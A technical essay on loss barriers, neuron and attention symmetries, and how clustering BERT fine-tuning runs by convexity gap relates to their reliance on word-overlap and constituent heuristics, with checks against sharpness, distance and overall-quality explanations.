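*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* reports large accuracy barriers between 50 functionally equivalent models, each about 99 percent accurate. Accuracy fell along all 1,225 lines between pairs of them, by 56 percentage points on average and by at least about 18.

Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that reordering neurons would remove the barriers between separately trained networks. As evidence, they reported no detectable difference between the barriers separating such networks and those separating randomly reordered copies of one network. In *Git Re-Basin* (2022), Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa objected that the same result would appear if every pair of solutions had a barrier between them, whether or not the two were equivalent. They gave more direct evidence with weight matching, which reorders one model's neurons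 to make its weights as similar as possible to the other's. This removed the barriers between some separately trained image networks in seconds, whereas the search by Entezari and colleagues had taken days and reduced the barriers only modestly.

Even for image networks, the success of matching depends on width. According to Kiss and colleagues, the original demonstration covered only networks 16 to 32 times wider than the standard design. In their own experiments, large barriers remained after matching at the standard width and at twice that width. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) complicates the explanation by reporting that the barrier was close to zero in sufficiently wide models with or without matching. Barrier heights from models of different widths are therefore hard to compare.

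#### The check on BERT siblings

Juneja and colleagues applied the methods from *Git Re-Basin* to neurons within each attention head (one of the parallel units that move information between words). The best alignment left every neuron where it was. They concluded that the basins are probably separate even after reordering, but noted that a better reordering might exist. Kwok and colleagues later applied weight matching to BERT and an image transformer, and it also found no reordering.

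This is expected because both runs start from the same pretrained weights, so neuron 17 in one run is likely to be most similar to neuron 17 in the other. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) reports related evidence from image networks. A reordering of neurons computed at the end of training also removed the error barrier at nearly every earlier stage, which suggests that neurons keep their roles for most of training.

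The check is still incomplete, because transformers have many symmetries besides reordering. In each attention head, a matrix of "query" weights affects the output only through its product with a matrix of "key" weights, so doubling all the query weights and halving all the key weights doesn't change the output. More generally, one can multiply the query matrix by any invertible matrix and cancel it in the key matrix. The same is true of the "value" and "output" matrices.

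Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, worked out how this freedom depends on the way a model represents word positions. The full freedom remains in models that add position information to the input, as BERT does. Much less remains in models with rotary encodings, which are now common in large language models and rotate the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on position. For a head of BERT's size, with 64 dimensions, the query-key transformation has 64 × 64 = 4,096 adjustable numbers when position information is added to the input, but only 64 with rotary encodings.

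#### Newer alignment methods

*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) groups such symmetries into four increasingly broad classes: reordering units, splitting and mixing them in fixed proportions, rotating or reflecting their values, and applying any invertible transformation. The paper also introduces learned matching, which starts from the result of weight matching and adjusts the symmetry transformations by gradient descent to lower the loss of mixtures near the midpoint of the line. The transformations don't change the function either endpoint computes, so a low barrier after matching shows that the second model has an equivalent version that connects to the first.

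In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) extended the method by transforming both models at once and including the symmetries inside attention heads. They tested it on separately pretrained versions of public models, including the Pythia language models.

| Models | No alignment | Weight matching | Best learned matching |
|---|---|---|---|
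| Small image transformers, CIFAR-10 (Theus and colleagues) | 1.69 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Small GPT-2 language models (Theus and colleagues) | 4.35 | 1.57 | 0.41 |
| Pythia, 160 million weights (Li and Shen) | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.18 |
| Pythia, 1 billion weights (Li and Shen) | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.23 |

Reordering alone does not explain these improvements. When Theus and colleagues allowed only reordering along the residual stream (the running list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to), barriers of 0.45 and 1.58 remained in their two settings. Learned matching mainly refined the rotation of the residual stream and hardly changed the order of neurons or heads that weight matching had found. This may explain an odd result in *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations* (2024), which studied BERT models pretrained from different random starts. When the researchers merged only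 the parts connected to the residual stream, the barrier was 4.95 with those parts in their original order and 7.34 to 9.38 with the orders found by matching.

The Pythia rows make the BERT check less reassuring. Weight matching left the barrier between Pythia models almost unchanged or slightly higher, but a broader search then removed most of it. The failure of weight matching on BERT siblings therefore doesn't rule out an alignment that nobody has found yet. However, siblings inherit a shared arrangement of neurons, whereas the Pythia models came from separate pretraining runs and never had one. This makes the symmetry explanation less likely for siblings, though a search limited to reordering cannot exclude it.

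Even a better search would not remove all doubt, because, as Tran and colleagues note, there is generally no way to certify that an alignment is the best one possible. They could test their own choice of head order in networks with four heads, which allow only 24 orders, and it ranked between second and fifth on average by loss barrier. BERT has 12 heads per layer, which allow about 479 million orders in each layer. Their method also found no linear connectivity between fully retrained language models on large datasets, but it would be risky to conclude that no connection exists, given how much learned matching achieved on Pythia. Learned matching has failures too. Li and Shen found a much higher barrier between versions of OLMo-7B, another open language model, than between versions of Pythia with 6.9 billion weights.

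Running learned matching on siblings from different clusters would be a stronger check than the one in the original study. If matching removed the barrier, the siblings' HANS-LO scores would not change, because the transformations preserve each model's answers. The siblings would still behave differently, but the barrier would no longer be evidence that the two rules occupy separate regions once symmetries are taken into account.

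### Narrow peaks, falling confidence and nearly identical endpoints

An eleven-point curve can also miss a peak that lies between two measured points. In the worked example, increasing the step size from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the measured convexity gap from 0.10 to 0.07, because the grid skips the midpoint. With steps of 0.5, all three measured losses are 0.45, so the measured gap is zero.

It is unclear how often this happens between BERT siblings. Kiss and colleagues report that barriers usually peak near the midpoint, which a grid of tenths includes. The "peak" in the full title of their paper (*Brief Unexpected Mid-Interpolation Peak*) is a small gain in accuracy, not a rise in loss. They trained 100 image networks at each of several widths, aligned them in pairs by weight matching, and measured 25 points on the line between each pair. Moving a short way from one network toward its partner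 raised test accuracy by 0.05 points at four times the standard width and by 0.18 points at sixteen times. Moving a short way toward a random point gave no gain.

The result still matters for grid spacing. At four times the standard width, they placed the improved model at α = 0.05, halfway between the first two points of a grid of tenths. With these gains, accuracy is better near both ends and worse in the middle, an upside-down version of the curve in the worked example. Loss can follow the same pattern. At the largest width, the improved models had a test loss of about 0.222, compared with 0.235 for the original networks. Barrier height is measured from the endpoints, so it would slightly understate the ridge between such low points. This doesn't show that coarse grids miss high barriers. A simple precaution is to remeasure a sample of pairs at 21 points, which roughly doubles the compute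 for those pairs.

Loss can also rise without any change in the model's answers. If the probability of the correct label drops from 90 to 60 percent on every example, accuracy stays the same while the loss rises from 0.11 to 0.51. In the experiments by Juneja and colleagues, mixtures on a barrier also had lower in-domain accuracy, so those barriers did not reflect only lower confidence. On HANS-LO, mixing two heuristic models lowered the loss considerably but did not consistently improve accuracy. Recording accuracy along with loss reveals such cases and requires no extra model runs.

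A zero barrier may only mean that the two endpoints are almost the same model. If the second derivative of the loss along the line between them stays above −M, and the endpoints are a distance d apart, the barrier is at most Md²/8, so halving the distance cuts this bound to a quarter. Two runs stopped after a few training steps would show no barrier, even if they would have gone on to learn different rules.

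Mrabah, Ben Ayed and Granger (2026), in *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem*, checked whether runs with no barrier between them had moved in different directions. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on one labelled image per class and found no barriers between runs with different seeds on three datasets. They then divided the distance between each pair of final models by the average distance the two had moved from the pretrained weights. This ratio is 0 for identical models and about 1.41 for two that moved equally far at right angles to each other. It was between 1.05 and 1.20 for their pairs, so the runs had moved in clearly different directions.

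However, the ratio does not show how far the runs moved from the pretrained weights. Two runs that barely moved could also score 1.20, and the training method in this study kept the models close to where they started. It is therefore best to also report the absolute distance and how often the two models give different answers. The MNLI siblings' HANS-LO scores are far enough apart to show that their answers do differ.

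## Grouping runs into clusters and comparing them with behaviour

The 4,950 convexity gaps among the MNLI runs ranged from almost zero to roughly 0.16, and those among the QQP runs reached roughly 0.35. Juneja and colleagues grouped the runs using spectral clustering, which needs only a number for each pair of runs and doesn't require these numbers to be ordinary distances.

### From gaps to clusters

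With two clusters, the method has three steps:

1. Convert each gap g into a similarity s between 0 and 1. The documentation of scikit-learn, a Python library that includes the method, suggests s = exp(−g² / (2δ²)). A gap of zero gives a similarity of 1, and a gap several times the chosen width δ gives almost 0.
2. Assign every run a number f, so that similar runs get similar numbers.
3. Split the runs into two groups with k-means, an algorithm that looks for two centers such that every run is as close as possible to the nearer one.

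The second step solves this problem:

```
minimize    the sum of s_ij (f_i − f_j)²  over all pairs of runs i, j
subject to  f_1 + … + f_n = 0   and   f_1² + … + f_n² = 1
```

The two conditions exclude the useless solution of giving every run the same number. The exact solution comes from the graph Laplacian, a matrix with −s_ij in row i and column j, and with each run's total similarity to all the others on the diagonal. Its eigenvectors are the lists of numbers that it only rescales, and each eigenvalue is the corresponding scaling factor. The smallest eigenvalue is zero and belongs to the useless solution, so the numbers f are the eigenvector with the second-smallest eigenvalue. To find k clusters, the method uses the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, which give every run k coordinates.

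In an example with five runs, A and B have a gap of 0.01, as do C and D. Each run in one pair has a gap of 0.06 with each run in the other. The fifth run, E, has a gap of 0.03 with each of the others. With δ = 0.03, gaps of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.06 become similarities of 0.95, 0.61 and 0.14. The solution separates the two pairs, with f = 0.5 for A and B and f = −0.5 for C and D, and places the ambiguous run E midway between them at f = 0.

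Juneja and colleagues used these positions to predict behavior. Each run's score is its distance to the first cluster's center minus its distance to the second's. With centers at 0.5 and −0.5, A scores 0 − 1 = −1, C scores 1, and E scores 0. K-means has to put E in one of the clusters, but the score shows it is borderline.

*A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (von Luxburg, 2007) explains that the second step approximates the problem of cutting a network in two. Minimizing only the total similarity between the two sides tends to split off a single point. A better criterion multiplies that total by (1/size of one side + 1/size of the other), which penalizes very small groups. Finding the best cut by this criterion is computationally intractable for large networks, but it becomes easy if f can take any value instead of only two. However, the resulting cut can be far worse than the best one.

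The user also has to choose the number of clusters. An algorithm set to find two clusters will return two, even if the runs form a single group. A large jump between consecutive eigenvalues can guide the choice. In the example, the eigenvalues are 0, 1.15, 2.77, 2.77 and 3.03. The largest jump comes after the second, which suggests two clusters. Von Luxburg warns that this method works well only when the clusters are distinct.

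If δ is too large, all similarities are close to 1 and the groups are hard to separate, while too small a δ isolates runs, which the algorithm may then return as clusters. Juneja and colleagues do not report which conversion or width they used, so anyone repeating the analysis should check that the clusters survive a range of widths. Their grid of all pairwise gaps, with the runs sorted by diagnostic score, provides a check that doesn't depend on the algorithm. On MNLI and QQP, it shows blocks of well-connected runs.

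### Results on the three tasks

The gaps are computed from in-domain loss, so the diagnostic sets played no part in forming the clusters. Any agreement between clusters and diagnostic scores is therefore an empirical finding rather than a result of how the clusters were formed.

| Test | Larger cluster, mean (standard deviation) | Smaller cluster, mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI accuracy | 84.4% (0.2) | 83.9% (0.2) |
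| HANS-LO accuracy | 30.1% (11.0) | 9.6% (3.3) |
| QQP F1 | 0.879 (0.001) | 0.872 (0.002) |
| PAWS-QQP F1 | 0.436 (0.005) | 0.424 (0.004) |
| CoLA in-domain correlation | 0.601 (0.017) | 0.600 (one run) |
| CoLA out-of-domain correlation | 0.537 (0.015) | 0.576 (one run) |

#### MNLI

Of the 100 MNLI runs, 88 fell into the larger cluster and 12 into the smaller one. The clusters differ by only half a point in MNLI accuracy, but that is large relative to the spread within each cluster, so one could object that the clusters simply separate better runs from worse ones. On HANS-LO they differ by 20 points, and none of the 12 runs in the smaller cluster scored above about 16 percent.

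Membership in the smaller cluster is good evidence that a run relies heavily on word overlap, but a run with this reliance could also come from the larger one. If scores in the larger cluster follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, eight or nine of its 88 runs also scored below 16 percent. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) therefore goes too far in describing a split by HANS-LO score as "essentially equivalent" to a split by connectivity.

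The means and standard deviations in the table imply that cluster membership accounts for about 29 percent of the variance in HANS-LO accuracy. Most of the variation is between runs in the larger cluster. The continuous score accounts for more of the variance, about 45 percent, based on its correlation of −0.67 with HANS-LO accuracy. Juneja and colleagues note that runs in the larger cluster behave a little more like heuristic models when they lie near the boundary.

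Two other ways of measuring the gaps predict HANS-LO about as well. Clusters based on training loss give a correlation of 0.70 in absolute value, so the method can work without held-out data. Clusters based on the area under the loss curve give 0.67, according to the plot in the published version. (The accompanying text is easy to misread as giving −0.49 for the area, because it describes the coefficient as "the same" just after quoting −0.49 for barrier height.) The convexity gap's advantage over the area is its much crisper clusters, since the two predict HANS-LO about equally well.

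#### QQP

The 100 QQP runs also formed distinct clusters. Performance on PAWS-QQP is measured by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "duplicate" answers that are correct) and recall (the share of true duplicates that the model finds). The correlation between the score and F1 has an absolute value of 0.64, nearly as strong as on MNLI.

The difference in how the QQP clusters handle scrambled word order is consistent but much smaller. The cluster means are 0.012 apart, and the best run in the smaller cluster reached about 0.433, close to the larger cluster's average. Both clusters also do badly. If 31 percent of the test pairs are paraphrases, as in PAWS-QQP as a whole, a model that always answers "duplicate" has a precision of 0.31, a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 0.47, which is higher than either cluster's average.

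#### CoLA

One of the 48 CoLA runs accounted for all the substantial gaps. The measure for this task is the Matthews correlation between a model's answers and the correct labels, which is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for random guessing. On sentences from the same publications as the training data, the outlier was indistinguishable from the average run. On sentences from other publications, it scored 0.576, which is higher than any of the other 47 runs and 2.6 standard deviations above their mean.

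Minimizing the clustering objective can split off a single run despite the penalty on small groups. Suppose the 47 ordinary runs all have similarity s to each other and similarity t to the outlier. Cutting off the outlier gives an objective of 47t × (1 + 1/47) = 48t. Dividing the runs into two groups of 24, with the outlier in one of them, gives 46s + 2t. The first value is smaller whenever t is less than s.

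This is the weakest of the three results. If barriers had nothing to do with generalization, the outlier would still have a 1 in 48 chance of being the best run, and a 1 in 24 chance of being either the best or the worst. The correlation between the score and out-of-domain performance has a magnitude of only 0.37, and the table's figures imply that the outlier alone would produce about 0.35. The score is therefore almost uninformative about the other 47 runs. With only one outlier, it is also impossible to tell whether runs like it would connect to each other.

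The isolated runs generalized worse than the rest on MNLI and QQP, but the isolated run on CoLA generalized better. Being in the smaller cluster therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a run generalizes worse, and someone who finds clusters on a new task still needs a diagnostic set to learn which cluster is preferable.

### What separates the MNLI clusters

Even the larger MNLI cluster averages well below the 50 percent that random guessing would give on HANS-LO. Its runs answer "entailment" to about 70 percent of the pairs where that answer is wrong, compared with about 90 percent for the smaller cluster. Passive sentences explain only part of the low scores. All 100 runs score close to zero on them, so the larger cluster averages about 37 percent on the other four constructions and the smaller one about 12 percent.

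Runs in the larger cluster rely less on lexical overlap, but they tend to treat a premise as implying every complete clause inside it. When Juneja and colleagues sorted the runs by accuracy on HANS pairs that violate this constituent heuristic, the runs that did well tended to be in the smaller cluster.

Juneja and colleagues therefore describe the larger cluster as syntax-aware and the smaller one as syntax-unaware. To apply the constituent heuristic, a model must know which stretches of a sentence are complete grammatical units, whereas the lexical overlap heuristic requires only a "bag of words", the set of words without their order. On this reading, models in both clusters use shortcuts, but only those in the larger cluster use syntax.

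Across the 100 runs, accuracy on the constituent-violating pairs correlates negatively with in-domain MNLI accuracy (−0.33), which supports this reading. Juneja and colleagues conjecture that runs that avoid the constituent heuristic have mostly failed to learn syntax rather than found a better rule.

But this doesn't explain how the smaller cluster gets more of these pairs right. All the hypothesis words in a constituent pair also occur in the premise, so a model that relied only on lexical overlap would answer "entailment" every time and score zero. The runs in the smaller cluster must also be using some other cue.

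The detailed HANS results from McCoy and colleagues suggest that none of the runs is a pure bag-of-words model. Two of the constituent constructions use much the same words in a different arrangement:

| Pair where the correct answer is "non-entailment" | Lowest run (%) | Highest run (%) | Mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. → The senators ran. | 14 | 70 | 41 |
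| Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned. → The doctors resigned. | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The lowest score among the 100 runs on the first construction was higher than the highest score on the second, whereas a model that ignored word order should do about equally well on both. All the runs, including the 12 in the smaller cluster, seem to treat the clause right after "unless" differently from the main clause, so "syntax-unaware" is best understood as a tendency.

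Runs also don't simply trade one heuristic for the other. If they did, accuracy on the two kinds of violating pair should have a strong negative correlation across the 100 runs, but Juneja and colleagues report correlations between the HANS categories that put it close to zero. The constituent scores also span a narrow range, since even the best run got only 24 percent of those pairs right.

Juneja and colleagues rejected the possibility that the clusters differ in their use of word position rather than syntax, because cluster membership predicts subsequence accuracy poorly. The subsequence heuristic can help distinguish the two explanations because applying it requires knowing the order of the words but not the grammar. Runs with low subsequence scores did tend to fall into the smaller cluster, but the pattern was less distinct than for the other two heuristics.

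The narrow range of subsequence accuracy, from 1 to 14 percent, weakens that argument because it left little variation to predict. Subsequence accuracy also has a correlation of 0.78 with HANS-LO accuracy, which the clusters predict fairly well. A better test would use a diagnostic set on which runs differed more in their use of word order.

### Behavior along the lines between runs

To see what happens between the clusters, Juneja and colleagues took the five best and five worst runs on HANS-LO and interpolated between their weights in pairs. They measured loss and accuracy on MNLI and HANS-LO at each step.

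| Runs at the two ends | MNLI loss toward the middle | HANS-LO loss toward the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Two generalizing models | Falls | Falls slightly |
| Two heuristic models | Falls, but less | Falls considerably |
| One of each | Tends to rise | No matching rise |

These ten runs are the most extreme of the 100, so they contrast more sharply than typical pairs would. The clustering used all 100 runs, so it is better evidence that the pattern extends to the rest.

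In the bottom row, the mixed models' HANS-LO loss has no peak corresponding to the barrier in their MNLI loss, so the barrier doesn't mean that they are worse at everything.

The most surprising result is in the middle row, where averaging two models that both rely on word overlap gives a model with much lower loss on examples where word overlap misleads. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the heuristic region contains models that generalize better than the ones training produced there.

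However, HANS-LO accuracy did not reliably follow the loss, so some mixtures may be less confident in their mistakes without making fewer of them. Juneja and colleagues take the mismatch as a sign that the mixtures differ in calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Anyone trying to repair a heuristic model by averaging it with other fine-tuned models should therefore check accuracy as well as loss.

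Curved paths show the opposite pattern. Juneja and colleagues trained a path with four bends between a heuristic model and a generalizing one so that MNLI loss stayed nearly constant along it, but HANS-LO loss rose to peaks. Models with low MNLI loss and poor HANS-LO performance are thus easy to find, even on a path that ends at a generalizing model. Juneja and colleagues remark that ordinary training still finds generalizing models.

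In maps of MNLI loss over planes through three runs, the barrier along the edges of the triangle formed by the runs was lowest for three generalizing models, higher for three heuristic models and highest for a mixture of the two. The heuristic models are thus somewhat less well connected to each other than the generalizing ones.

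## Ruling out simpler explanations of the clusters

Cluster membership could predict HANS-LO accuracy even if the clusters had nothing to do with different rules. The smaller cluster might just contain the worse runs, or runs in sharper parts of the loss surface, or runs whose weights ended up far from the others. (Differences in neuron order are another candidate, but nobody has found any between BERT siblings.)

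### Overall quality

Models that do better in-domain usually do better out-of-domain too, so the smaller cluster's low HANS-LO scores could simply come from slightly worse models. Juneja and colleagues raise this objection. To compare how well each test separates the clusters, they take the differences between the larger cluster's mean and both the mean and the best run of the smaller cluster, and divide each by the larger cluster's standard deviation. For MNLI accuracy, the means are (0.844 − 0.839) / 0.002 = 2.5 standard deviations apart.

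The last column below repeats the comparison of means, using the square root of the mean of the two clusters' variances as the standard deviation.

| Test | Difference between means | Larger cluster's mean minus smaller cluster's best run | Difference between means, using both clusters' spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI accuracy | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| HANS-LO accuracy | 1.86 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| QQP F1 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 4.4 |
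| PAWS-QQP F1 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| CoLA in-domain correlation | 0.06 | 0.06 | – |
| CoLA out-of-domain correlation | −2.6 | −2.6 | – |

#### MNLI

The MNLI figures don't clearly favor either side. The means are further apart in-domain than on HANS-LO, which supports the objection. Juneja and colleagues rely instead on the best run in the smaller cluster, which is 1.3 standard deviations below the larger cluster's mean on HANS-LO and 1.0 below it in-domain. If scores in the larger cluster are roughly normally distributed, about 14 of its 88 runs score below that best run in-domain, and eight or nine do on HANS-LO.

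Both comparisons are fragile. The ratios come from numbers reported to only three decimals, so the 2.5 could actually be anywhere from 1.6 to 4.0, and the 1.0 anywhere from 0.4 to 2.0. The difference between 2.5 and 1.86 also disappears in the last column, because HANS-LO scores vary much less in the smaller cluster than in the larger one.

Results on the constituent heuristic are better evidence against the objection that the smaller cluster just contains worse runs. Worse runs should score lower on every diagnostic set, but the runs in this cluster tend to score higher on pairs that violate the heuristic, even though avoiding the heuristic is associated with lower in-domain accuracy. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the clusters differ in awareness of syntax rather than in overall quality.

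This reply answers the claim that the smaller cluster is worse at everything, but it is weaker against the claim that the cluster's runs simply learned less. A run that learned less syntax would apply the constituent heuristic less often, rely more on word overlap and probably score slightly lower on MNLI. "Syntax-unaware" and "slightly worse" could then both describe runs that learned less.

The in-domain difference is also too large to come from complete word overlap alone. Half a percentage point is about 49 of the 9,815 validation pairs, but the validation set contains only about seven counterexamples to the strict overlap rule if they are as rare there as in the training data. The clusters must therefore also differ on more ordinary examples.

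#### QQP and CoLA

The objection is much stronger on QQP, where in-domain F1 separates the clusters far better than PAWS-QQP does. Even allowing for rounding, the cluster means differ by at least 4.0 standard deviations in-domain and at most 2.9 on PAWS-QQP. The absolute differences (0.007 in-domain and 0.012 on PAWS-QQP) are also small enough that a slight general loss of quality could produce both. On MNLI, by contrast, the clusters differ by half a point in-domain and 20 points on HANS-LO.

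QQP also has no diagnostic set on which the smaller cluster does better, so it has no counterpart to the constituent result. Juneja and colleagues accept that in-domain performance tracks the QQP clusters more closely, and suggest that the word-order heuristic behind PAWS-QQP may not correctly describe how the clusters differ.

CoLA looks like the best evidence against the quality explanation, because the isolated run is average in-domain and the best of all runs out-of-domain. The paper's text gives the in-domain difference as 0.6 standard deviations, but the 0.06 in its table is correct, because (0.601 − 0.600) / 0.017 = 0.06. The smaller difference strengthens the researchers' case, although the evidence still comes from a single run.

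#### A regression that would test the objection

McCoy and colleagues published the scores of each MNLI run, and Juneja and colleagues released their code, so anyone could fit this model:

```
HANS-LO accuracy = a + b × (in-domain accuracy)
                     + c × (cluster score) + error
```

If c stays large, in-domain accuracy doesn't account for the link between clusters and HANS-LO. Quality could account for the whole link only if it correlated strongly with both the cluster score and HANS-LO accuracy. The sizes of those two correlations would have to multiply to 0.67, the size of the correlation between the score and the accuracy, so neither could be below 0.67.

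However, the regression controls for quality using in-domain accuracy, which is a noisy measure. Figures from Zhou and colleagues suggest that only about 44 percent of the variance in BERT's MNLI accuracy reflects real differences between runs. Controlling for accuracy therefore removes only part of the effect of quality, so c could stay above zero even if quality were the full explanation. A larger in-domain test set, or a regression that corrects for measurement error, would reduce this problem.

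#### One validation set for two measurements

Juneja and colleagues measured the convexity gaps and the in-domain scores on the validation set, because the test labels are not public. Peculiarities of those examples could affect both measurements and make the clusters look more closely related to in-domain accuracy than they are. This casts doubt on the in-domain rows of the table, which are the main evidence for the quality explanation. It does not affect HANS-LO, whose examples were not used in the clustering.

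Clusters based on training loss predict HANS-LO about as well as clusters based on validation loss, so the link to HANS-LO doesn't depend on the validation examples. The researchers did not plot the training-loss clusters against validation accuracy, which would have measured the in-domain link more fairly. Measuring every gap on the same 512 validation pairs and calculating accuracy on the other 9,303 would also work.

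### Sharpness

A minimum is sharp if small changes to the weights raise the loss steeply. If heuristic runs were in sharper minima, the loss would climb quickly along any line leaving them, and this climb could look like a barrier between two regions. Juneja and colleagues tested this with a measure called ε-sharpness:

```
sharpness(w) = 100 × [maximum of L(w + δ) − L(w)] / (1 + L(w))

where the maximum is over all changes δ that satisfy
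|δ_i| ≤ ε(|w_i| + 1) for every weight i
```

They set ε to 0.00001, so a weight of 0.05 could change by at most 0.0000105. If the worst allowed change raises the loss from 0.40 to 0.47, the sharpness is 100 × 0.07 / 1.40 = 5. To search for the worst change, they took 8,192 steps in directions that increase the loss, and after each step moved any weight that had gone too far back to its limit. (The paper reports using 32,768 examples from a validation set that has only 9,815, so the exact sample is unclear.)

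ε-sharpness turned out to be a poor predictor of HANS-LO accuracy, and a linear regression on cluster membership did significantly better.

*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) measured sharpness differently on 50 of the same 100 runs, limiting the change in each weight to a proportion of that weight's size. Doubling an attention head's query weights and halving its key weights doesn't change the model's output, and with this limit it doesn't change the sharpness either. It can change ε-sharpness, because that measure's limit includes a "+ 1".

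They calculated the worst-case rise in loss and the average rise over random changes, each at three sizes of change, with and without an adjustment for the scale of the model's outputs. They compared the results with test error using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of runs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

| Type of sharpness (six versions each) | Tau with MNLI error | Tau with HANS-LO error | Tau with error on constituent-violating pairs |
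|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | −0.11 to 0.05 | −0.24 to −0.09 | −0.21 to −0.07 |
| Average-case | −0.37 to 0.04 | −0.58 to −0.16 | 0.05 to 0.24 |

All twelve values for HANS-LO are negative, so sharper runs tended to make fewer errors, which is the opposite of what the sharpness explanation predicts.

Average-case results from Andriushchenko and colleagues suggest that sharpness can help tell these runs apart, although they conclude that it is not useful for this. If the two measures were unrelated, tau across 50 runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.10, so chance cannot plausibly explain a value of −0.58, even as the most extreme of twelve. In normally distributed data, that value corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about −0.79, which is stronger than the cluster score's 0.67. But the result depends heavily on the size of the weight change used to measure sharpness. Tau weakens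 to −0.31 when the size is halved and to −0.16 when it is doubled.

Runs with higher average-case sharpness did better on HANS-LO and, at the two smaller sizes, on MNLI, but slightly worse on the constituent pairs. The larger cluster shows the same pattern, so average-case sharpness may partly reflect the division between the clusters. Among the study's fine-tuned CLIP models, sharper models also did better on shifted data. The researchers suspect that learning rates caused this, since lower rates produced sharper models. Siblings all have the same learning rate, so their pattern must have another cause. A regression of HANS-LO accuracy on both average-case sharpness and the cluster score, for the same 50 runs, would show whether each helps predict accuracy when the other is included.

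Even if sharpness predicts HANS-LO, it is unlikely to explain the clusters. Sharpness describes how steeply the loss rises around a single run. If barriers depended only on the sharpness of the two endpoints, barriers between a heuristic run and a generalizing run should be higher than those between two runs of one kind and lower than those between two runs of the other. In the loss maps, however, groups that mixed the two kinds had the highest barriers.

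### Distance between the weights

The Euclidean distance between two runs is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their weights. Juneja and colleagues found that clustering runs by this distance gave very distinct groups, which also predicted diagnostic performance on both MNLI and QQP. They suggest that basins may force runs apart, and that the resulting distances could be the main factor determining a run's strategy.

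They also consider an extreme case with no separate basins, in which every run lies on the edge of a single round hill. Suppose the loss at distance r from the center of the hill is 1 − r², so that it is zero on the circle r = 1, where the runs lie. The midpoint of a line of length d between two runs is at distance √(1 − d²/4) from the center, so the loss there is d²/4. The convexity gap then depends only on the distance between the runs. It is 0.25 at distance 1 and rises to 1 for runs on opposite sides of the hill. Runs bunched together on opposite sides would therefore look like two clusters even without separate basins.

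To test this possibility, the researchers plotted distance against convexity gap for all pairs of runs, and fitted separate lines to pairs within a cluster and pairs in different clusters. Distance increased more steeply with the gap for pairs within a cluster. The researchers infer that being in the same basin affects distance differently from being in different basins, though they found no sharp division between the two kinds of pair.

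The round hill could also produce different slopes. On the hill, d = 2√g for a gap g, so the slope is 1/√g, which falls from 7.1 at a gap of 0.02 to 3.2 at a gap of 0.10. Pairs within a cluster mostly have small gaps, so a straight line fitted to them would be steeper than one fitted to pairs from different clusters, even though all the pairs lie on the same curve.

A better test would compare pairs of runs that are equally far apart. If only distance mattered, pairs that span two clusters would have no larger gaps than pairs within a cluster at the same distance. The clusters should come from one set of examples and the gaps from another, so that measurement noise doesn't create a difference. Each run appears in 99 pairs, so the 4,950 pairs are not independent. Repeating the comparison many times with the cluster labels shuffled among the runs would show how large a difference could arise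 by chance.

Distance does not determine barriers in BERT generally. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned pairs of models that were identical except for a small change to one copy's weights at some point during training. For BERT, they found almost no correlation between distance and barrier on CoLA or on QNLI, which tests whether a model can judge if a sentence answers a question. The correlation was clearer for OLMo-1B, a language model fine-tuned on math word problems, and strong for small image networks. Some ResNet-50 image networks had no measurable barrier between them despite ending up about 40 units apart.

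These results make it less likely that distance alone produces the MNLI barriers, but they aren't conclusive, because the BERT pairs came from other pretrained copies of BERT and other tasks, and the study measured barrier height, not the convexity gap. One could test this on the original MNLI runs by regressing HANS-LO accuracy on two cluster scores, one computed from distances and one from convexity gaps. The two scores probably agree on most runs, so separating their effects may require many more than 100 runs.

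Someone who only wants to find likely heuristic models could start with distance, because calculating it requires no labelled examples or model evaluations. But distance alone does not show whether the average of two models would perform well, which the barrier measures directly.

### Two imposed clusters, twelve runs and one checkpoint

The algorithm would have returned two clusters whatever the data, and HANS-LO accuracy also varies with a run's position within its cluster. The cluster score accounts for about 45 percent of the variance in HANS-LO accuracy, while cluster membership alone accounts for about 29 percent. Position within a cluster therefore accounts for at least 16 percentage points, more than half as much as membership.

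To check whether two groups are needed, one can predict HANS-LO accuracy from the score alone, and then from the score and group membership together. If membership doesn't improve the prediction, a gradient describes the behavior just as well. One can also look for structure without assuming clusters by mapping the runs as points according to their barriers, as in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*. This would show whether the BERT siblings form two groups, but only if the points fit the measured barriers better than they did in that study.

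The MNLI result also depends on the 12 runs in the smaller cluster, but 12 runs are enough to rule out chance as the reason for their low scores. The standard error of the 20.5-point difference in HANS-LO accuracy is about 1.5 points. Even if 30 of the 100 runs had scored as low as these 12, the probability that 12 randomly chosen runs would all be among those 30 is less than one in ten million.

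Twelve runs are too few to describe the heuristic group in detail, though. They form only 66 of the 4,950 pairs, so just over one percent of the measurements show whether heuristic models connect to each other. In a stronger test, the researchers would fix the measure, the similarity width and the number of clusters in advance, cluster new sibling runs, and predict which ones will score low on HANS-LO before testing any of them. This would also show whether choices made on the original 100 runs had exaggerated the result.

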